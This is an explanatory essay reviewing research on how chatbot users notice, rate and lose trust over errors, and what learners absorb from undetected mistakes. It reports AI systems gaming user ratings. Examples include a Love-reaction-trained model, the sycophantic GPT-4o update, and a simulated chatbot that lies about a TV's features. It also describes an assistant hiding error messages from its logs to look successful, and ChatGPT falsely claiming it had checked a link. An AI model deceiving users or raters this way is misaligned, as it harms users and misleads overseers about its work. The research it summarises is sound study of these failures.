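Real users also reject some right answers, and the formula does not account for this. If a chatbot correctly tells a shopper that nothing in the shop meets her needs, she may rate it poorly and never find out that the answer saved her money.

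### How often users respond

Few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations included a rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction.

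Some users don't know that they can rate answers. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, asked people why they had not submitted feedback. Of the 78 who gave a reason, 27 didn't know about the option, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 7 were unsure how to do it.

People object in words more often than they press a feedback button. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each user message that followed an assistant reply. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. They point out that tone reflects what the user thinks of an answer, not whether it is correct. A developer may be frustrated by a right answer she doesn't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

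Estimates of how often users give feedback in public conversations depend heavily on what counts as feedback. WildChat is a collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. Dissatisfaction was about two and a half times as common as satisfaction. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) uses a broader definition and reports feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations.

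Neither figure measures how often users detect errors. Factual error is only one of nine kinds of dissatisfaction in *WildFeedback*, alongside complaints about style and missing detail. Both figures also exclude conversations that ended after a single answer, which made up a third of the conversations in the Google logs. Those users may have been satisfied, given up, or left believing a wrong answer.

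*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the replies that do exist as useful for understanding users but noisy as training data. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), most training relies on coarse signals about a whole answer. A thumbs-down on a six-paragraph answer, for example, doesn't show which paragraph was wrong.

Users who object don't always get an honest explanation either. When the laptop user complained, ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked. Erdal found 24 conversations in which users pursued an error over several turns. Some corrected the chatbot, some tested it with questions they could already answer, and others complained or asked whether it had hallucinated. He chose errors that users could recognise immediately, so we can learn little from these conversations about how people react to errors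 they discover later.

Users sometimes discover an error later and return to complain. Kim Kardashian, who was studying law, told an interviewer that ChatGPT's answers had made her fail tests and that she went back to yell at it. To learn from such a complaint, a company would have to work out which earlier answer was wrong.

### How companies use ratings

Meta has trained a model on users' reactions to its chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues collected a million of these messages, labelled each by whether it had received a Love reaction, and trained a reward model to predict the label. They then trained an LLM with this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version that gave the Love reward a small weight received 9.7% more Love reactions than one trained without it, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more.

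The model drew more heart reactions, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too hard for these reactions, the model ended its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also penalised some appropriate refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal.

The researchers chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. But returning doesn't show that the answers were right, since a user who never discovers an error has no reason to leave over it. The researchers also warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. If a user gives a Love reaction and later discovers an error, the reaction still counts as a success in the training data.

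OpenAI uses ratings both to train models and to decide whether to release them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. Ratings, preferences and usage looked good among a small group of users who tried the model before launch. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update.

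OpenAI watched early usage and feedback from a much larger group of users, and began to withdraw the GPT-4o update three days after completing the release. User feedback therefore helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative under the formula because it can mean either that the answer was right or that the error hasn't come to light yet.

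The same gap affects tests of accuracy. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4, it reported that the model's answers were 18% less likely to contain an error than GPT-5.2's on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. This is a sensible way to find difficult prompts, but it leaves out those where no user noticed an error. The result may therefore not hold for the kinds of questions where errors come to light late or never.

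### Approval before and after acting

Conversations with Claude provide rare examples of ratings from people who have already acted on an answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million of these conversations for disempowerment potential, which they define as the risk that a conversation leads a user to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit her own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

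In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-ups than average. But in about 50 instances, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values, but stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. This is consistent with people lowering their ratings only when they realise something has gone wrong. However, these conversations were unusual, and the people in them may differ in other ways. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to confirm a conspiracy theory may rate any agreement highly.

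The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. A user who regretted a message a week later, or told a friend instead of Claude, would look satisfied.

### Showing raters the outcome first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to fix the problem by letting raters see the consequences of an answer before they rate it. They distinguish the value a user foresees from the value she would see in hindsight. In simplified form:

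foresight value = sum over outcomes of (probability the user gives the outcome × its value to her)

hindsight value = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given what she does × its value to her)

An answer can raise the first of these just by changing her beliefs. In the main experiment, a shopper consults a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs. If the product has the feature, her score is the price of the cheapest product that has it divided by the price she paid.

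Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she leaves with a score of 0. A dishonest one tells her the cheapest set is 8K, and she is 95% sure this is true. Her foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so at the end of the chat she prefers the dishonest chatbot. Her hindsight value is −1, because the television she bought is not 8K.

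Training with hindsight works as follows:

1. A simulated shopper, played by a larger language model, talks to chatbots in two shops and decides what to buy in each.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The simulated shopper sees the outcomes and picks the shop that served her better.
4. Training moves the chatbot towards the kind of answers she preferred.

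The comparison model's training skipped the second step, so it rewarded whatever pleased the shopper at the end of the chat. With one training method, the model's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while shoppers' average score fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight gave a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher average score, 0.18.

The simulated outcomes only have to be independent of what the chatbot told the shopper, so that it can't earn a better rating by misleading her. They don't have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the small chatbot model itself to simulate them, shoppers still scored 0.12.

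Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each version. Each participant had a product requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about features and prices, and it gave prepared answers. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

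| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the chatbots. It might have picked the one that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, participants' first ratings were not significantly linked to how well their purchases turned out.

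### How far the shopping result goes

The result is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide serious errors, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The chatbots were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. Shoppers in the study could learn about features only from the chatbot, so they couldn't catch a lie before giving their ratings, whereas real shoppers can read the product page. Wen and colleagues' reward model had a similar limitation because it never saw the passage.

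Simulated shoppers provided all the ratings for training. The researchers compared them with people in ten scenarios, each with 30 participants, and the simulated shopper preferred the same shop as the majority every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a simulation that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about 5% of the time.

A more recent experiment gives a reason to be cautious about simulated raters in general. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that models had revised with and without the user's feedback. The answers revised without feedback fixed the user's problem less often, yet in most settings an AI judge preferred them. The simulated shoppers had an easier job than this judge because they knew exactly which feature they needed. No one seems to have published a repeat of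 the shopping experiment with current models and real purchases.

Even in hindsight, users also can't detect errors that the outcome doesn't reveal. In most of the training, shoppers learned only about the product they had bought. One shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model had them too. The shopper got what she asked for and could not have known that she had overpaid. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who wrongly believed that no product was suitable would not have found out.

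Some consequences also take longer to arrive than any rater can wait. Liang and colleagues prove that, for an idealised rater who sees N steps into the future, the comparison between two answers differs from the ideal one by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest value per step − lowest value per step) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a month, γ is 0.9 and each month is worth between 0 and 1. The maximum error is then 9 with no hindsight, about 2.5 with one year of hindsight and about 0.7 with two. More hindsight always lowers this maximum, but six months of hindsight won't help if the consequences arrive in the seventh month.

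Simulation avoids the wait and spares real people the consequences of bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. A model can check a television's listed resolution far more easily than it can predict how a career change will turn out.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes the evidence of an error already exists when the user rates the answer, but she can't see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of ChatGPT searching the web, where the user rates the answer without seeing the pages ChatGPT read. Agents that carry out long tasks on a computer do even more work that the user doesn't see.

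The paper's main example is an AI assistant that installs software. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose that a rater assigns 0 to not trying, −5 to a visible failure and −6 to a hidden failure, which is harder to fix. She sees a log that shows no error and thinks there is a 25% chance that it hides a failure. She values the log at 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5, compared with −5 for a visible failure. With these numbers, hiding the failure earns a better rating unless she is more than 83% sure that such a log hides one. She may discover the failure the next day, when the software doesn't run.

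Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The raters overestimate the assistant's work by more than they would overestimate the best possible work. The term doesn't imply that the assistant intends to deceive anyone.

They also describe an opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the assistant does worse work to prove that it did something. If raters suspect that a silent log means nothing happened, the assistant may learn to produce long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

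Their main theorem is that training on such ratings leads to at least one of these problems whenever the best-looking behaviour is not the best one. Compared with the best behaviour, the best-looking one looks better but is worse, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

The theorem assumes unlimited ratings and a rater who makes only random mistakes in comparing what she believes about each piece of work. It doesn't show how often the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best in practice. Liang and colleagues add that the theorem leaves out what happens to the user after the interaction, which their own work studies. The two problems can overlap, because a failure that is hidden at first often becomes obvious later.

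Lang and colleagues show that training can sometimes correct for what raters can't see, if the trainer knows exactly what raters believe when they see each log. In the example with long logs, this is enough to work out what the raters really want. It isn't enough in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the trainer can't infer from their choices how much they mind the suppression. Correcting for raters' beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, though the researchers attribute one of those results to luck.

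No company knows its users' beliefs in that much detail. The researchers also mention a more practical option, which is to combine many ratings that are easy to collect with a few harder-to-get ones from people who can see everything. For the fig tree, that would mean asking a few gardeners again in spring.

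## How trust changes when errors are found and when they are missed

Users, like raters, can judge a model only by the errors they notice. That is why the shopper who noticed one error in five took a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time to be 98% accurate. In general, leaving false alarms aside:

perceived error rate = error rate × hit rate

If she knew her hit rate, she could divide the error rate she observes by it to recover the true 10%, but she would need to know how many errors she had missed. False alarms also change her estimate. The user in the earlier worked example doubts 5% of right answers as well, so she flags 6.5 answers in 100, of which two are real errors, and would put the chatbot's accuracy at 93.5%. That is closer to the true 90%, but only because she counts 4.5 right answers as errors.

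A model can therefore lose trust, as it can lose ratings, when its errors become easier to see. Suppose a new version of the shopper's chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, but users notice 80% of its errors. Its perceived error rate is 4%, twice that of the old version, although it makes half as many mistakes.

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of people using chatbots for computer security tasks, reports that participants in its pilot lost trust in a chatbot when its directions through the Windows menus didn't match what they saw on the screen. Users get no such sign when advice about a firewall is bad. One participant in the main study received bad firewall advice with correct directions for applying it, opened the wrong application by mistake, and then distrusted the chatbot completely. The participant was right to distrust the chatbot, but did so because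 of their own mistake rather than the bad advice.

Missed errors don't lower trust and may make people more confident in themselves. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to a faulty chatbot raised participants' confidence in themselves. In Park and colleagues' study, participants agreed with a verdict almost as readily when they had missed a flaw in the reasoning as when the reasoning was sound.

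### When nobody reveals the answers

The formula assumes that people keep a fair count of the errors they notice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that they often don't. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, which was about a question the student was unsure of, it always argued against the student's answer.

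Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Assistant right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Correct answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |

When participants didn't see the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In a third experiment, students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not. It ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and felt very sure about. Among students who had seen the correct answers, 67% gave up their own answer when a previously reliable assistant disagreed, compared with 21% when the assistant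 had been unreliable. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, students with the always-wrong assistant kept their own right answer 47% of the time when it disagreed with them in the first four conversations. They must have doubted some of what it told them, yet they followed it in the fifth conversation as often as students with a perfect assistant did. Evidently, people can resist an adviser's error without concluding that the adviser is bad.

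Missed errors didn't build up trust either. When students weren't given the correct answers, their willingness to follow the assistant started high and didn't change systematically from one conversation to the next. However, five short conversations may be too few for trust to grow, and agreement was already near 90% in the last one, which left little room for an increase.

### How much a noticed error costs

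In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) made sure that people noticed every error. Their 577 US participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram, the written request and the result. Afterwards they saw a summary of how often the tool had failed. It failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

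Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The computer drew a random price and sold them the attempt if their bid was at least that high. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the attempt is worth to them, so the bids measure how much people were willing to rely on the tool after seeing it fail.

More errors reduced reliance only slightly, with the average bid falling from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The value of an attempt fell much more, from 45 cents after one error to 25 after five, if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate. This comparison is rough because participants wrote the requests for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their wording, and because cautious people bid less than a gamble is worth.

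The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. People who saw easy failures bid slightly less (23 cents compared with 25), but the difference could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, five easy failures clearly reduced bids more than five hard ones only among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI.

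The researchers suggest that people may not mind odd failures as long as the pattern is clear, as it was in this study. LLM errors seldom follow such a clear pattern. The researchers propose an experiment with scattered failures, which might find a larger effect.

People also revise their stated beliefs slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

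Suppose a user thinks an assistant is 80% accurate and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. One wrong answer makes that eight out of eleven, so her estimate should fall to about 73%. If she adjusts it only half as much as she should, it falls to 76%. Biswas and colleagues worked out how firmly people held their beliefs by asking how they would react to a right or a wrong answer. Noise in those replies would make people seem to adjust less than they really do, so the estimate of "half" may be too low.

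Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. A participant who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That judgment seems too harsh, since the same system did all three tasks and a person with no other information could reasonably learn something from its record. But the carryover does mean that errors in grammar can discourage people from asking about pictures, where this AI was right nine times out of ten.

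### Do people forgive machines less than people?

An early study of this question, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), examined statistical forecasts rather than chatbots. In its first experiment, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts next to the real outcomes. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

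Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting model's predictions were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, although the model was more accurate in all five of their studies. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, this held even for people who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing the human's mistakes, which were usually larger, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. The researchers called this reluctance *algorithm aversion* and attributed it to people losing confidence faster in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake.

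The finding only partly applies to LLMs. People do rely less on an LLM after noticing its errors, but 61% of the students who argued with GPT-4.5 still sided with it after four errors in a row, even with the correct answers in front of them. In a fourth experiment by the same researchers, participants followed LLM advisers more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%).

That experiment also found that the gap between advisers with perfect and mixed records was wider when the adviser was an LLM. The paper describes this as LLMs gaining more from a good record. But the same gap would appear if LLMs lost more from a bad one, as algorithm aversion predicts, so the result doesn't show whether people forgive machines less. The low bids in the diagram experiment are also hard to interpret. People who had seen a single failure bid 27 cents for something worth about 45, but every participant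 saw at least one failure, so we don't know what people would have bid after a perfect run.

Several features of the original experiments made aversion more likely than it is with a chatbot. A forecast of a student's exact rank is nearly always at least slightly off, so the model repeatedly looked wrong. Participants could use their own forecasts instead, whereas people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer. In the business-student experiments, participants also had to commit to one forecaster for all ten paid predictions. Chatbot users can edit the drafts they get, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up by the same team, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

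Aversion isn't universal, even with simpler algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to how widely people already rely on automated advice about films, routes and partners.

### Confident errors and slow recovery

An error may reduce trust more if the system sounded sure of it. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then found out if they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up.

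The control group saw informative confidence scores throughout, with lower scores on wrong answers than on most right ones. A second group saw ten answers with informative scores, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 more answers with informative scores. The second group bet 5 cents on average and got 78% of its verdicts right, while the control group bet 7 cents and got 89% right.

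The AI was also wrong about 30% of the time for the control group, but those errors came with low confidence scores, and the group's bets rose as the game went on. These hedged errors therefore seem to have done little damage to trust in the system. But participants could win money on a hedged error by betting that the answer was wrong, so the bets measure trust in the confidence scores more than trust in the answers. A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence scores, and its bets fell too, though by less. Extra errors can't explain that drop, because there weren't any.

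The researchers varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be due to chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but errors beyond the fifth did not lower them further.

Trust was slow to come back. People who had seen five confident errors bet 5.4 cents on average up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, while the control group's average rose from 6.6 to 6.8 cents. The group that had seen the errors did improve its verdicts, from 86% correct to 90%, close to the control group's 92%, so it had largely relearned how to read the scores but was still reluctant to bet on them.

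The game lasted about seven minutes, so "slow" here means over dozens of questions rather than weeks. The best evidence over a longer period comes from *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* by Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and again after a ten-day project with it. Average trust rose over the study, although students named wrong suggestions as one of the main reasons for trusting it less. After the project, they felt that some tasks still needed a competent programmer.

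Half of the students had never used Copilot before, an instructor had just demonstrated what it could do, and there was no comparison group. The surveys also couldn't show how a student's trust changed in the days after a particular error. A chatbot that admits its mistakes might regain trust sooner, but *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested this with one error in one conversation, not repeated mistakes. Nobody seems to have followed LLM users for months to see whether their trust recovers.

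### What people say and what they do

Surveys cover longer periods, but they rely on what people remember and choose to report. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how encountering made-up content had affected them. Of those who used LLMs, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen a little and 31% said it had fallen significantly.

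The 49% may include some participants who had never knowingly met an error, so it doesn't show that trust survives errors. The 31% may overstate the loss of trust, because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination and some seem to have lost trust while filling it in. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

People changed their habits less than their trust. Two reported using LLMs less as supporting tools, and another had gone back to ordinary searching. Others became more careful about what they used a chatbot for, or kept using it as before but with more suspicion. "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less", one explained. About one in ten said they trusted a chatbot only when a mistake wouldn't matter.

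Users' reports of checking answers need even more caution. In this survey, 38% said they always verified what an LLM told them, but some of them also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. Pew's browsing records, in which hardly anyone opened a source cited in an AI summary, also suggest that people overstate how often they check.

The same mismatch appeared in the controlled experiments with GPT-4.5. Students who never saw the correct answers rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as often in the last conversation. They may have held this opinion too weakly to act on it, or formed it too late, since they gave the ratings after that conversation. In the diagram experiment, failures on easy tasks lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did,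 but had no clear effect on their bids.

Reliance can also fall further than stated trust. After seeing the statistical model's forecasts, Dietvorst's participants were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still bet on the human. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which features of the task changed how much people relied on advice without changing their reported trust. A company that surveys its users' trust after a week with many errors could easily misjudge how many will leave.

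### The cost of trusting too little

Users who have been misled by an LLM's error may then reject its right answers along with its wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues note that this *underreliance* can do as much harm as overreliance and that researchers have studied it less. They cite work in which people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when the model was far more accurate than humans and its predictions came with explanations.

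The harm from losing trust after an error depends on what the user does instead. Suppose she would get 60% of questions right by herself and the model gets 90%. If she notices an error and decides to answer the next 20 herself, she can expect 12 right answers instead of 18. If the model gets only half of such questions right, she can expect 12 instead of 10. She can't tell from the error alone which case she is in.

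In the betting game, the group that saw five confident errors earned $1.58 from the 19th question onwards, compared with $2.07 for the control group, although both groups were using equally good systems by then. Some of the 49-cent difference came from worse verdicts and some from smaller bets on correct ones. In Dietvorst's first study, the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, so those who turned the model down gave up about 40 cents.

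Past errors are only one reason people rely less on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention people overestimating their own ability. Biswas's participants were less likely to hand a question to the AI when they felt confident they could answer it themselves, regardless of how accurate they thought the AI was.

Too little trust may also be harder to correct outside the laboratory. Participants in the betting game kept seeing the system's answers whether or not they trusted it, and their bets still hadn't recovered after 45 more questions. A gardener who stops using chatbots because one was wrong about her fig tree won't see the correct answers that might restore her trust.

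## What people learn from wrong answers they did not catch

Users who miss an error don't know they were misled, and some of them will learn the wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that the median of a list is the number in the middle, but leaves out that she has to sort the list first. When a practice question asks for the median of 3, 9, 8, 1 and 4, she answers 8, but the right answer is 4.

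Researchers can use four measures of how an uncaught error affects a learner, and they tend to call all of them "learning". They can mark her answers during practice while she still has the chatbot, test her without it immediately afterwards, test her without it weeks later, or check whether she can judge new cases by herself, such as whether a newspaper has calculated a median correctly.

These measures can give different results. If she copied the 8 without reading the explanation, she got the practice question wrong but didn't learn a false rule that she could apply on the test. If she read the explanation and believed it, she will probably get the test question wrong too. By the following month she may have forgotten the rule or heard the correct one in class.

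### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics in a Coursera-style online course and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the course material. Their 177 participants, who included college students and older adults, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. They earned a small bonus for reporting bad replies, using a button under each reply.

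Learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a group that met no errors.

The 15% is a reporting rate. Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so the hit rate may be higher. Without a false alarm rate, the 15% also doesn't show how well learners could tell right replies from wrong ones.

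The gap in practice scores is at least 30 percentage points, but much of it may be due to the faulty chatbot's failure to help, as it was in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The comparison group used a chatbot that gave right answers, so the difference between the groups is probably larger than what learners lose by using a faulty chatbot instead of none.

Interviews and surveys suggested why so few people checked. Some learners looked an answer up only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, since a student who has never heard of a median knows nothing that would conflict with the false rule. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. In these cases, learners didn't check partly because they knew too little to be suspicious, so not checking is hard to separate from not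 being able to recognise an error. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on chatbot design, also mentions mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell furthest in different groups, women and people who knew less statistics beforehand. Reporting may partly reflect how confident people feel about complaining in English. With 177 participants, each of these groups was fairly small, so the differences need to be replicated before anyone bases policy on them.

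Undetected errors also lowered learners' *self-efficacy*, their belief that they could do the work. By contrast, access to a faulty chatbot raised people's confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Perhaps the results differ because a learner who struggles with problems after following a chatbot she trusts concludes that she is bad at statistics, while someone who solves a few puzzles and moves on never struggles.

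### What a quasi-experiment can show

Li and colleagues call their setting *quasi-experimental*, meaning that random assignment alone did not determine the groups they compared. They could plant an error, but learners chose when to consult the chatbot, and researchers cannot assign a learner to notice an error.

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, explains how they deal with this. It examined a program that marked computer science students' short written answers. The researchers could not assign students to have a wrong answer marked right without forcing them to write wrong answers, so they let students answer freely and recorded what happened. Before collecting data, they listed factors that could affect both the grader's mistakes and the students' learning, such as how confident a student felt about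 a question, and then adjusted for them statistically. This removes the influence only of factors that the researchers thought of and measured.

In the statistics course, such factors are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more, particularly because the chatbot's errors concerned the topics in the problems. It is less certain that *undetected* errors did the harm, because learners who caught an error may have known more statistics to begin with, or cared more, and so would have done better anyway.

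### Two experiments with milder results

In *Math Education With Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people practise high-school-level maths and then take a test of new but similar questions without help. In their first experiment, with 1,200 participants, some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem and others also saw an explanation by an LLM. The explanations raised test scores, most for people who had tried the problem before reading the explanation.

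In the second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. Kumar and colleagues report that people who read these learned less than those who read correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answer.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them 12 maths problems covering three topics. The LLM feedback was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another, and always wrong for a third. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners took a test before and after practice, and scores rose significantly more in the group whose feedback was always wrong than in the group with no feedback.

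Doing better than no feedback is not very hard, though. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which learners who practised maths without help gained only 1.85%, compared with 17% for those with ChatGPT's help. Steinbach's two tests also used identical questions, which can raise scores in every group but can't explain a difference between groups.

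Part of the conflict with the statistics course comes from differences in when the studies tested people and which groups they compared. Li and colleagues' striking figures come from practice, while learners could use the faulty chatbot, and compare learners who met errors with learners who didn't. Steinbach and Kumar tested people after practice. Steinbach compared wrong feedback with no feedback, and Kumar compared wrong explanations with both correct explanations and an answer alone. In Kumar's comparison of wrong and correct explanations, which is the closest to Li's, people also did worse with the wrong ones.

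Surprisingly, people learned something useful even from feedback that was always wrong. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, a 2026 study of multiple-choice exercises, chatbot answers helped students on some tasks and hindered them on others, but it is unclear which features of a task make the difference.

### Did learners notice the errors?

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed that something was wrong, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the maths. Several of their results fit this explanation. Learners judged the feedback to be less accurate when it contained more errors. The always-wrong group was also more confused and spent more time on the problems than the group without feedback.

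Learners' prior knowledge of maths made no detectable difference to how much wrong feedback affected their learning. This fits less well with the idea that noticing errors helped, because learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback and so should have gained the most from the always-wrong feedback. However, an experiment with about 63 people per group could easily miss such a difference. The extra time might also have helped whether or not learners noticed any errors. Researchers could test this by giving the group without feedback the same amount of time on each problem.

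The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is the most like ordinary users, and it did not improve significantly. It may still have gained almost as much as the others, since a gain that misses significance can be close in size to one that reaches it. But half-wrong feedback could plausibly be worse than feedback that is always wrong, because a learner who finds three errors in a row can stop relying on the feedback and work things out for herself. When half the feedback is right, she has to decide each time whether to believe it. Current chatbots are wrong much less often than that, which gives users even less reason to become suspicious, so we probably can't infer much about these users from the always-wrong group.

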